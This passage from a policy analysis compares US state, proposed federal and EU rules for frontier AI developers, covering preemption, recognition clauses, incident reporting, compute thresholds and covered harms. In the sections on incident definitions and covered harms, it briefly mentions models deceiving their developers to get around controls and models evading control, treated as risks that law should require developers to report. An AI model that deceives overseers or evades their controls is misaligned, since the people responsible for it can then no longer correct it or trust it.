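- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending must also write and follow a safety framework, and undergo a yearly compliance audit.
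- Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, a developer must also hire a licensed organization to assess continually whether it reduces catastrophic risk to an acceptable level.

The revenue and spending tests cover the previous 36 months. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final one up to 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The company could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

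The bill's preemption clause is narrower than the June draft's. It covers transparency about catastrophic risk, independent audits and incident reporting, and it preserves state laws that protect minors or regulate how people use AI. The summary mentions no end date. It also leaves unclear whether the clause overrides existing state laws, since the clause bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" but its sponsors aim it at three existing acts. If the clause only blocked new duties, the developer in San Francisco would face a federal regime on top of the three state ones.

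The Senate proposal could go furthest. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) relays a Reuters report on talks among Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar. Developers would have a duty of care requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

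### After the November elections

None of this is law. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork to survive the midterm elections but thinks they could bring a federal standard. Democrats are set to control both chambers from January 2027. Thune and Cruz will then lose the power to schedule votes and committee hearings, so any Senate bill will need support from Democratic leaders.

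The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action as of September. Trahan announced on November 19 that she had released a summary of an updated version, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The original bill expires with the current Congress in early January unless both chambers pass it first. If it expires, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

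To pass a law, a Democratic majority also needs President Trump's signature, or two-thirds of each chamber to override his veto. In June, Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) described the White House as skeptical of strict requirements on companies. The administration has since agreed on voluntary commitments with the largest developers, but it could still reject the duties that Democrats would want in exchange for preemption. The state acts will probably still be in force when New York's and most of Illinois's duties begin on January 1.

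### What a federal law could leave uncovered

The main objection to a single standard is that a federal law could displace state duties before equivalent federal duties were in place. If Congress passed a law like the June draft in July 2027 and it displaced the Illinois act at once, the audits that Illinois requires from January 2028 would never start. The federal draft gives developers up to a year to hire a licensed auditor, so the first federal audits might not begin until July 2028. Congress could prevent this gap by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement took effect.

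A definition can also create a gap. Under the state acts, a critical safety incident includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Future of Privacy Forum found that the June draft left this out. If Congress had passed that draft, no American law would have required developers to report such deception unless it met another part of the definition. The sponsors put deception back in the July bill, so public criticism of a draft can catch such errors. But when one state's law leaves something out, other states' laws may still cover it.

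Whistleblower protection is another weak point. The June draft protected employees who reported violations of federal law, but not those who warned the government about a serious danger that broke no law. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the July bill gives whistleblowers no route for reporting violations. California's protections might survive, because they fall outside the subjects on which the bill preempts state law.

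Other critics worry about losing state laws that don't exist yet. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the June draft would turn the current floor on state legislation into "a federal ceiling". Bullock (2026) makes the same point in more detail in *Congress Should Do Something*, published by the Institute for Law & AI. He thinks the most important losses would be the laws that state legislators might pass from 2027 to 2029, as the risks become harder to deny.

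Bullock also doubts that courts would read the June draft's ban narrowly, because they have often considered a state law's practical effect as well as its wording. The Supreme Court once held that a federal law on slaughterhouses displaced a California ban on selling certain pork, because the sales ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated. By similar reasoning, the draft could displace a state rule on chatbots if companies could obey the rule only by changing how they train their models. He thinks the draft would almost certainly displace Texas's ban on developing AI with the intention of producing child sexual abuse material, although it has no child safety provisions of its own.

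The July bill's narrower clause addresses much of this, but the bill's thresholds create another problem. The responsible official could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by rule, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. If a dangerous model fell below the compute threshold, Congress would have to amend the law before the federal duties applied, and the states might be unable to act in the meantime.

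No federal law could remove the EU's duties, because Congress can't displace European law. Full preemption would reduce the frontier AI laws that apply to the developer in San Francisco from four to two, but the developer would still have to prepare documents for the AI Office if it sold its model in Europe. Only an arrangement with the EU, such as a recognition clause, could reduce that remaining duplication.

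### Fewer duties or stronger ones

People who call for a single standard can want opposite things from it. Some mainly want companies to have fewer duties. The clearest example is the 2025 moratorium, which would have suspended many state AI laws and, as Bullock puts it, replaced them with "essentially nothing". CCIA's objections to audits are another example. Others want stronger duties than the states can provide, and want them to come from one well-funded federal source.

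*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), the press release for the bill, quotes two cosponsors who support it for different reasons. Republican Scott Franklin praises it for sparing smaller innovators "unnecessary federal red tape". Democrat Suhas Subramanyam calls the situation "a four-alarm fire" and the bill only a first step. They would probably disagree about the next bill.

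Bullock makes the fullest case for stronger federal duties. He notes that xAI complies with California's law by publishing a cursory framework, and that the state has no realistic way to demand a better one. In Illinois, the developer pays its auditor and the act gives no agency explicit power to write detailed audit rules, so auditors could compete for business by being lenient. A federal agency could license auditors, police their conflicts of interest and set minimum standards for frameworks.

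He also points to June 12, 2026, when the administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public. Whether or not the decision was wise, officials improvised it with powers meant for other purposes and gave the company no due process. Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through the Act's own emergency orders.

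Bullock nevertheless concludes that the June draft would do more harm than good as written, because it would preempt too much. He would accept an even trade in which Congress replaced the state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports with strong federal rules on the same subjects. His insistence on strong federal rules suggests that he isn't simply seeking fewer duties.

Omaar's complaint about duplicate filings can support either fewer duties or stronger ones, since one federal filing would replace several state ones in both cases. The case for fewer duties also needs an argument that the duties do little good. The case for stronger ones depends on the Commerce Department using its new powers, and Bullock notes that Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally signaled skepticism about AI safety concerns. If the department set low minimum standards, state attorneys general could enforce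 them, but their states couldn't set higher ones.

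## The case for several regimes that recognise each other's filings

A developer could answer to several regulators and still do much of its paperwork only once. For example, it could write one incident report that California, New York, Illinois and Brussels would each accept. Each regulator would keep its own staff, judgment and power to act. Supporters of this approach agree with Omaar that near-identical filings are wasteful, but they don't want to leave only one regulator in charge.

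The case for mutual recognition depends on whether a second regulator helps mainly by requiring another report or by reading the same one independently. Suppose a company's report leaves out the crucial fact about one serious event in ten, and each regulator misses one in five of the events that the report describes properly. One regulator alone then misses 28% of events. Two regulators who read the same report independently both miss about 14%. Two separate reports with independent omissions would reduce this to about 8%, but the same employees would write both from the same records and would probably leave out the same things, so on these assumptions most of the benefit comes from having a second regulator read the report.

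### How the state clauses work

All three state acts contain a recognition clause, a provision that lets compliance with one regime count as compliance with another. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws*, a law firm's comparison of the clauses, finds the same basic procedure in each:

1. A state agency designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document with requirements substantially equivalent to the state's own, or stricter.
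2. A developer that wants to use the federal standard files a declaration with the state.
3. The state treats the developer as complying with the matching state duties for as long as it meets the federal standard. A breach of the federal standard counts as a violation of state law.

Suppose Congress passed an incident reporting law, Cal OES designated it, and the developer in San Francisco filed a declaration. If the developer then failed to report an incident as the federal law required, California's attorney general could sue even if the federal government did nothing. This is the main difference from preemption, which would end the state's own duties.

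The details come from California's clause (as published by the legal research site Counsel Stack), the amended New York act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who designates the federal standard | Cal OES, by regulation | Office in the Department of Financial Services, by regulation | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, on its website |
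| Wording | "may" | "may" | "shall" |
| State duties covered | Incident reports | Incident reports | The act as a whole |
| Federal standard must require independent audits | No | No | Yes |
| State must get a copy of each federal incident report | No | Yes, at the same time | No |

Morrison Foerster read the Illinois clause as covering safety frameworks, audits and incident reports. The clause's wording is broader, because it treats a developer as complying "with this Act", which also contains fees, ownership statements and whistleblower protections. But the clause applies only "to the extent" that the developer meets the federal standard, so it is unclear whether a federal law without whistleblower protections could excuse a company from the Illinois ones.

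The Illinois clause is also the hardest to use. A federal law that dealt only with incident reports could qualify in California and New York but not in Illinois, because it would not require audits. If a federal law kept the 15-day deadline of the June 2026 draft, a developer might be able to use the federal report in California but still have to file separately, and sooner, in New York and Illinois.

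New York's requirement to send copies matters because it lets a second overseer see the report. Under California's clause, a developer that reported an incident to the federal government would not have to tell Cal OES about it. From January 2027, Cal OES must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, and the summary could omit any reported only to the federal government. The New York State Senate's version requires one more email from the developer, and both overseers receive the report.

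Some duplicate demands would remain even if recognition worked as intended. The developer would still send its quarterly summaries on internal use to both California and New York, because neither state's recognition clause covers them.

### No federal standard to recognise yet

No state appears to have designated a federal standard by early December 2026. There is little to designate because no federal law yet requires developers to report critical safety incidents, and Morrison Foerster treruns qualifying standards as still to come. The Illinois clause will require the state's agency to designate a standard from January 2027, though there may not be one by then.

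The clauses don't reduce duplicate filings between states either, because all three are limited to federal standards. For example, Illinois requires an ownership statement much like New York's, but neither state accepts the other's. New York requires a new statement at least every two years, and Illinois requires one every year.

None of the three acts recognises the EU's regime either. Reports to the AI Office and state filings can't substitute for each other. The AI Act lets some foreign testing bodies certify high-risk AI systems if their country has a suitable agreement with the EU, but this doesn't cover filings about general-purpose models.

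A developer can still reuse its own work without anyone's permission. All three states accept a transparency report as part of a larger document, such as the system card that companies often publish with a new model. One published safety framework can also serve several regimes if it covers everything they require. OpenAI's governance framework sets out the protocols that California's act requires, according to CIO Dive, and the company has also signed the EU's Code of Practice. But Freshfields' *Compliance in a Global AI Market* (2025) warns that California's incident reporting duties "mirror, but do not replicate" the EU's, and that companies will have to plan for the differences. Lawyers still have to check reused documents against each law, even though reuse saves some of the writing.

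The White House Accord's forthcoming minimum standards probably won't qualify for recognition. The clauses accept guidance documents as well as laws, so a federal standard could qualify even if it were voluntary. But the Accord's standards are internal ones that each company is to have for its own controls, and they wouldn't be a federal document unless a federal body issued them. None of the Accord's four commitments specifies which incidents a company must report or how soon. For Illinois, the federal standard would also have to require an audit equivalent to the state's, and a promise to hire an auditor wouldn't meet that requirement.

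The warning system that Emil Michael is to build for the Super Intelligence Force is more promising. If the task force published guidance on which events to report and when, California and New York could consider designating that guidance. A developer that filed a declaration would then turn a voluntary federal standard into a duty that a state could enforce. The developer could withdraw the declaration, but would then have to report under the state's own rules again.

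### OpenAI's letter to California

OpenAI asked for much broader recognition before SB 53 became law. On August 11, 2025, seven weeks before Governor Newsom signed the act, the company's chief global affairs officer sent him a letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025). Lehane asked California to treat developers as complying with its requirements if they had signed "a parallel regulatory framework" such as the EU's Code of Practice, or had a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. OpenAI had announced the week before that it intended to sign the Code, and it already worked with CAISI, so it expected to qualify by both routes.

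Lehane argued that this would avoid duplication and that national bodies can carry out tests "that a state simply cannot do", because the tests need sensitive information and national security expertise. This is a good reason for California not to build its own laboratory for testing whether models can help make biological weapons, but a weaker reason to drop the state's other requirements. A federal test before release gives California no information about an incident six months later, and an agreement to allow testing doesn't by itself protect an employee who reports a danger.

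The letter proposed giving developers credit for signing the Code, but didn't explain what should happen if a signer broke it. Under the clauses that the states later enacted, a developer gets credit only to the extent that it meets the recognised standard, and a breach counts against it in state law. The letter also didn't account for the Code's lighter reliance on publication compared with SB 53. If California had accepted a signature in place of its own duties, the public could have lost access to developers' safety frameworks.

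In *The Safe Harbor Trap*, the pseudonymous Substack writer nomadsvagabonds called the letter "a sophisticated attempt at regulatory arbitrage", in which a company picks the regime that suits it and uses it to avoid another. OpenAI's motives are hard to know, and its public position has since changed. Crowell & Moring report that OpenAI endorsed Illinois's SB 315, including the audits. In August 2026, after its own cybersecurity incidents, it asked California for more regulation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

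California adopted little of the letter's idea. Its clause applies only to incident reports, and it covers federal standards but not the EU's. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a bill introduced in February 2026, came much closer. A developer with a suitable safety protocol could have complied by agreeing to be bound by the EU's Code, or by making a testing agreement with a federal agency that let the government release information about its evaluations of public models. The bill would also have accepted compliance with another state's "substantially similar" framework, which none of the three enacted laws does.

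In return, the bill would have reduced the developer's paperwork and also protected it from liability if its model helped cause at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, unless the developer had acted intentionally or recklessly. A legislator could reasonably support recognition without the liability shield. Illinois enacted SB 315 with neither the shield nor the recognition of foreign and other states' rules.

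### One form, several readers

Regulators could reduce duplication without deciding whether two laws are equivalent. The three states' acts each require an incident reporting mechanism with the same four items: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The three agencies could start by agreeing on one web form, probably without changing any law.

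A form that also worked for Brussels would be harder to write. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compared the European Commission's draft reporting templates with frameworks from the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, and from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. They found that the three seek different information:

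- The Commission asks at first only what went wrong and what the likely cause is, and leaves the root cause for a final report.
- The OECD wants causes sorted into categories from the start, such as human error, intentional misuse or relying too much on the system.
- CSET wants more technical documents, and also asks how far the harm can be remedied.

The Commission's template includes an "end date" without defining it, so one company might enter the day it fixed the system and another the day the harm stopped.

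Sidhu and colleagues propose their own template as a starting point, but they point out that a template can't reconcile different legal definitions of an incident. Those differences cause more friction than differences in how incidents are classified, because legal definitions determine who has to report. Classification schemes can exist side by side because they serve different purposes. If an event counts as an incident under EU law but not under California law, no one has to report it to Cal OES, even if both regimes use the same form.

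Regulators could share a form more easily if the first report were short. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, suggest a simple notice where fast reporting would interfere with the response, followed by a fuller report after the event or when officials request one. The four items in the state acts could serve as the notice for every regulator, and each regulator could then ask further questions of its own. This would keep some of the benefit of having overseers who look for different things.

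Regulators can also pass reports to each other. Arnold and Llerena note that once a company has produced the information, most of the cost has been paid, so governments should get it to the officials who can use it. The state acts differ in what they allow:

- California and Illinois expressly let officials send incident reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. They give no such permission for summaries of the risks from internal use.
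- New York lets its office send both kinds of document to "other governmental entities".

Arnold and Llerena find the restriction on internal-use information confusing, because summaries of that information may contain the facts that matter most for national security. Companies often use their most capable models internally before anyone outside has access.

Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act could allow sharing in the other direction. It lets the Commission and EU member states exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries if they have a confidentiality arrangement with them. Arnold and Llerena want the United States to use it because the AI Office will receive reports that bear on American public safety. But the article only permits an exchange, and governments still have to negotiate the arrangement. It also isn't clear that an office of one US state could join on its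 own.

Sharing can also make reports less informative, because a developer that expects its report to reach five enforcers may have its lawyers remove anything the law doesn't strictly require. Sharing alone doesn't reduce the developer's work, because the developer must still file wherever the law requires. Sharing mainly helps when only one regulator is entitled to the report and another needs the information.

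### What happened in cybersecurity

American cybersecurity regulators have tried to solve the same problem on a larger scale. In a 2023 report to Congress, *Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting to the Federal Government*, the Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, administered by 22 agencies, and seven more that agencies had proposed. It recommended shared definitions and deadlines, a model form, and a study of whether one web portal could take all the reports.

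Three years later, an electricity or water company could still have to report a single incident to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition, according to Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization*.

The main hope for change is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022. It will require companies that run critical infrastructure to report serious incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours, and ransom payments within 24. Under its recognition clause, a company that already has to send another federal agency substantially similar information in a similar time doesn't have to report again to CISA if the two agencies have an agreement and share the reports. Both agencies would then see the report, as both overseers do under New York's AI act.

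The clause can't help anyone until CISA's rule takes effect. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 and missed the October 2025 legal deadline for finishing it. In July 2026, SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) attributed part of the delay to a shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that CISA sent the final version to the White House on October 1 and that it was still under review on November 10. Many commenters on the proposal had asked for closer alignment with other federal rules. Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) quotes National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as saying in September that "a lot of attention" had gone into this.

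More than four years after Congress passed the act, its recognition clause had not yet saved a company from filing a report. In October, Starks (2026) reported in *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* that the government was meanwhile close to finishing new rules that make contractors report breaches within 72 hours. CISA released a more detailed voluntary form on November 9, but Mascellino notes that the agency didn't say whether companies would use the same form under CIRCIA. The clearest progress is that several newer rules share a 72-hour deadline, so a company can at least plan one response.

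In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a different solution, a single entry point run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. A company would submit a report once, and the portal would pass it to each authority entitled to it. Every legal duty would remain in place, so the authorities wouldn't have to accept one another's rules as equivalent. The proposal covers reports under EU laws on cybersecurity, data protection, finance, electronic identity and critical infrastructure, but not reports of serious incidents under the AI Act. Companies would start using the portal about 18 months after the law takes effect, so it could not have been in use by late 2026.

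The AI regimes have an easier task in some ways, because there are far fewer of them and the three state acts share most of their definitions. But Congress can order the 22 federal agencies to cooperate, and no single body has that power over California, New York and the European Commission. So far, the states have reduced their differences faster by copying each other's wording, as New York did in its amendments, than by recognising each other's filings.

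### Who sets the shared standard

The main objection to recognition is that it moves power to whoever writes the recognised standard. If all three states designated the same federal guidance document, the agency that issued it could change what developers report in all three by editing the document, without a vote in any state legislature.

The states have some protection if the federal standard no longer qualifies. California and New York must then revoke its designation, and Illinois must update its guidance. Under preemption, they could not do this. Morrison Foerster adds that the clauses may make courts less likely to decide that a future federal law displaces the state acts by implication. But a state official would have to notice that the federal standard had weakened, conclude that it was no longer "substantially equivalent", and act against the wishes of companies that relied on it.

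Recognising a standard also extends its omissions to every regime that accepts it. If the June 2026 draft, which left out deception by models, had become a federal standard and California had judged it equivalent overall, a developer using it could have stopped reporting such deception to California. If New York had also judged it equivalent, the deception could have gone unreported in both states. Recognition would also leave in place the omissions that the state acts already share, which became apparent in the incidents of 2026.

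Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) raised a similar concern about making California's law the national model in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). ARI objects that lawmakers acknowledged in the act that it may go out of date, but relied on a yearly agency report to deal with this. ARI also wanted agencies to have the power to set and enforce standards. A shared standard that nobody can easily update would become outdated everywhere at once.

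Recognition between states could also let developers choose the most lenient deadline. If California, New York and Illinois accepted compliance with any one of their laws, a developer could follow California's 15-day deadline in all three. The states could prevent this by accepting only rules at least as strict as their own. California would then accept a report made on New York's schedule, but New York wouldn't accept one made on California's. The strictest state would in effect set the deadline for any developer that wanted to file only once.

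Accepting another regulator's judgment is also riskier than accepting its paperwork. In the bank examinations that Agarwal and colleagues studied, supervision became softer once federal agencies accepted state examinations in place of their own. A shared incident report avoids this problem if each regulator still reads it and decides for itself what to do. The Illinois clause is closer to the banking arrangement, because a federally required audit could replace the state's own, and the clause doesn't require anyone to send Illinois the result.

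## Which models, companies and harms each regime covers

The three state acts define a frontier model, a large company and a catastrophe in almost the same words, so they mostly cover the same models, companies and harms. The EU defines all these terms differently, so a model, company or harm can fall under its rules but not the states', or the other way round.

### Which models count

California's SB 53, in AGORA's copy, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with "computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". Foundation models are trained on broad data for general use and can be adapted to many tasks. New York uses the same definition, as does the Illinois General Assembly's engrossed text of SB 315, which predates the governor's signature. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that the signed Illinois act closely follows the California and New York laws.

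The count includes the first training run, fine-tuning (extra training on a narrower set of examples) and reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned good scores.

Later training can add a lot of capability, which is a good reason to count it. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three Anthropic models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, predicted text about equally well after the first stage of training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of capability tests.

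The acts still count each model's operations separately. A company could use 6 × 10^25 operations to train a base model and 3 × 10^25 more for each of three specialized versions. It would have used 1.5 × 10^26 in all, but each version's total, including the base model's training, would be only 9 × 10^25, so none would be a frontier model.

The threshold of 10^25 operations in Article 51 of the EU's AI Act only creates a presumption of systemic risk. A recital, one of the explanatory passages before the articles, includes "pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning" in the total. The state acts don't mention the computing used to generate synthetic data, which is training material produced by another model. A model trained on a stronger model's outputs could therefore have a higher total under the EU act than under California's.

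A provider can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for AI lab staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026), describes the duties as binding unless the AI Office grants such a waiver. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. It considers factors such as the model's size, test results and number of users.

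No state official can do the same for an individual model. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, legislators narrowed SB 53 to exclude foundation models below the compute threshold. They also removed the attorney general's power to change, by regulation, which developers the bill covered. The California Department of Technology can recommend a new definition, but the legislature has to enact it.

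A frontier model that another company modifies using relatively little computing power probably falls outside all four laws. Suppose a startup downloads another company's 2 × 10^26 model and spends 10^24 operations retraining it to ignore its safety rules. The result is still a frontier model, because the original training run counts toward the threshold. But California and New York treat the startup as a frontier developer only if it "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power itself to meet the threshold. The Illinois text omits that phrase and is less clear. In the EU, Commission guidelines from July 2025 suggest treating a company that modifies a model as its provider if the modification takes more than a third of the original computing power, and the startup used only 0.5%. The original developer still has duties for the model it released, but no one has to assess the altered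 version.

### Claude models below the state threshold

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) relays a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that the figure includes reinforcement learning. The states' broad way of counting therefore doesn't obviously push these models back over the threshold.

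"Most" suggests that at least one model used more. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the post, guesses that the Mythos and Fable models did, though this isn't a company figure. A single such model, even an unreleased one, would keep Anthropic covered by the acts as a company. California and New York define a frontier developer as anyone who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, and set no time limit. Illinois uses the present tense, "trains, or initiates the training of", which leaves more room to argue that a company can stop being covered.

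But most state duties concern a company's frontier models, not everything it makes. For a large developer that has trained one model above 10^26 and then releases another below it, the statutory texts give these results:

| State duty | Effect for the smaller model |
|---|---|
| Transparency report, with summaries of risk assessments | Lapses |
| Regular summaries of risks from internal use | Lapses |
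| Critical safety incident reports | Lapses, though California and Illinois encourage voluntary reports |
| Safety framework | Company must still have one, but it only has to apply to frontier models |
| Illinois audit | Continues for the company, but checks only the duties that remain |
| Ownership statements and fees in New York and Illinois | Continue while the company develops or runs a frontier model in the state |
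| California whistleblower protection | Continues |

California's whistleblower protection still applies to models below the threshold because that part of the act uses a broader term, covering catastrophic risks from any "foundation model" of a frontier developer. An Anthropic employee who manages such risks could therefore warn the attorney general about a smaller Claude model and still be protected. Illinois protects warnings about danger only if they concern frontier models, so the same employee would need to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

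The law is less clear when a company's safety framework promises safeguards for all its models. California can fine a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", so the attorney general could try to enforce the promise for a smaller model too. The company could answer that the act defines a framework as protocols for catastrophic risk, which under the act only a frontier model can create. The text supports both readings. The company could avoid the dispute by narrowing its framework.

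A company that has never started training a frontier model has no duties under any of the three acts. It might still publish safety reports out of habit or because customers expect them, but it could stop without breaking the state laws.

California's legislators set the threshold to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and acknowledged in the act's findings that such companies' models might one day need a law of their own. The models Kaplan describes come from one of the largest developers, and some were at the frontier, so the reason for excluding small companies doesn't apply to them.

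Crowell & Moring reported in 2026 that only a handful of models exceeded 10^26 operations, but that analysts projected about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models had typically been too high. If estimates for other companies are also too high, the acts will cover fewer models than these projections suggest.

The errors in those estimates also make the threshold hard to enforce, since an outsider may not be able to tell which models are above it. When the Department of Technology reviews the definitions, it has to consider whether people other than the developer can verify them and whether a company can know before training that the act will apply. A capability test would be easier for outsiders to verify, because they can test a released model, but it would make it harder for a company to know before training whether the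 act will apply. California is also considering stronger duties, and on November 18 it released next steps on "mandatory safety standards and oversight", according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

Kaplan's disclosure probably changes much less in Europe. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is below the state threshold but at five times the EU's. For a Claude model of that size, the AI Office may be the only one of these regulators that can legally demand a risk assessment.

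### Which companies count

The states' $500 million revenue test includes the revenue of affiliates (companies under the same control), so a small lab controlled by a big corporation counts as large. The revenue can come from any business. A supermarket chain with $600 million in sales would qualify if it trained a frontier model, but a lab that had raised $5 billion from investors and sold nothing would not.

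That lab would have to publish only a basic transparency report listing its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. None of these items describes what the model could do if misused. The lab would also have to report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but no state would require it to assess that risk. New York and Illinois, like California, reserve their main fines for large developers.

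New York's act applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state", but this limit excludes very few public models. Crowell & Moring read all three acts as covering any developer whose models people in the state can use, which in effect means every major frontier developer in the world.

New York's exemption for academic research at its universities also covers Empire AI, a research computing consortium. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that California has no such exemption. A New York university that trained a frontier model and offered it to Californians could therefore have to produce a transparency report under California's law while being exempt from New York's. Few universities could afford a training run of that size, so the difference has little effect for now.

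The EU has no revenue test for these duties. The Act applies to a company that places a model on the EU market, which means supplying it there in the course of a commercial activity, for payment or free of charge. The lab with no sales would have to meet all the systemic risk duties if it launched a free chatbot in Europe. A company of any size can avoid these duties by not offering its model there.

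### Which harms count

Under the state acts, a catastrophic risk must involve a "single incident" that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as damage.

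Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable models that has "a significant impact on the Union market" and can spread at scale. The impact can come from a model's reach, or from harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act sets no minimum number of deaths. The Code of Practice requires every signatory to assess four specific risks, which Kodama and Chen list as weapons of mass destruction, cyber offense, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

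| Danger | State acts, above the harm threshold | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Yes, if expert-level | Yes |
| Cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattack that a person directs with a model's help | No | Yes |
| Model evading control | Yes | Yes |
| Murder, assault, extortion or theft by an unsupervised model | Yes | Not listed separately |
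| Large-scale manipulation of beliefs or behavior | Only if it amounts to one of the crimes above | Yes |

The third row probably shows the most important difference. Suppose a criminal gang uses a model to find flaws in hospital software, then directs the attack step by step and causes $2 billion of damage. The danger of such an attack is not a catastrophic risk under the state acts, however large the damage, because the model hasn't helped with a weapon of mass destruction, acted without supervision or escaped control. The acts would probably apply if the gang had picked a target and left the model to work alone overnight, but none of them defines how much oversight is "meaningful".

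Manipulation is partly covered too. The states' list of crimes includes "theft by false pretense", so a model acting without supervision could qualify if it swindled people out of more than $1 billion in a single incident. A thousand separate frauds of $2 million each would do as much harm, but none would reach the threshold.

Some dangers may fall outside every regime. The state acts exclude risks from the "lawful activity of the federal government", and the AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. If a government lawfully used a model in a weapon that caused a disaster, these laws might have given no regulator a reason to look for the danger beforehand.

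Three of the Code's four risks have at least a partial counterpart in the state acts. A developer that tests whether its model can help make a biological weapon will therefore use the result in its reports to both the EU and the states. It only has to run the test once, so the duplicated work is writing up and checking the result for each regime. The EU also asks for work on harmful manipulation and human-directed cyberattacks that the state acts don't require.

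### Models used only inside the company

The state acts cover frontier models that a company uses internally, even if it never releases them. Their definition of catastrophic risk covers risks from a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment", and a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a frontier model. A large developer's safety framework and regular risk summaries therefore have to cover unreleased models.

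The public learns much less about models used only internally, because a developer must publish a transparency report only when it deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party. Giving outside testers access doesn't count as deployment if testing is the main purpose. A large company could therefore run a powerful model internally for a year and describe its risks only in confidential summaries. A small frontier developer doesn't have to send these summaries, but it must report critical safety incidents involving an internal model.

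New York's territorial limit matters more for models used only inside a company than for public models. If a company develops a model in San Francisco and uses it only there, New York's act doesn't apply to that model, and the company owes New York no summary of its risks. If an engineer in the company's Manhattan office uses the model, it is arguably "operating" partly in New York, and the duty would apply. So whether this filing is a duplicate could depend on where the company's staff work.

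The EU's position is less clear. Kodama and Chen quote the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". A recital adds that the duties shouldn't apply to a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service and don't affect people's rights. But the same recital says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties by themselves, so a company that never meant to sell its model in Europe would have a strong argument that the Act doesn't apply.

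The states therefore fill a gap that the EU may leave, but only above 10^26 operations. If a company kept a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations for internal use, the state summaries wouldn't cover it and the EU's duties might not either. Kaplan's figure suggests such a model could be among the most capable in the world.

### Three invented developers

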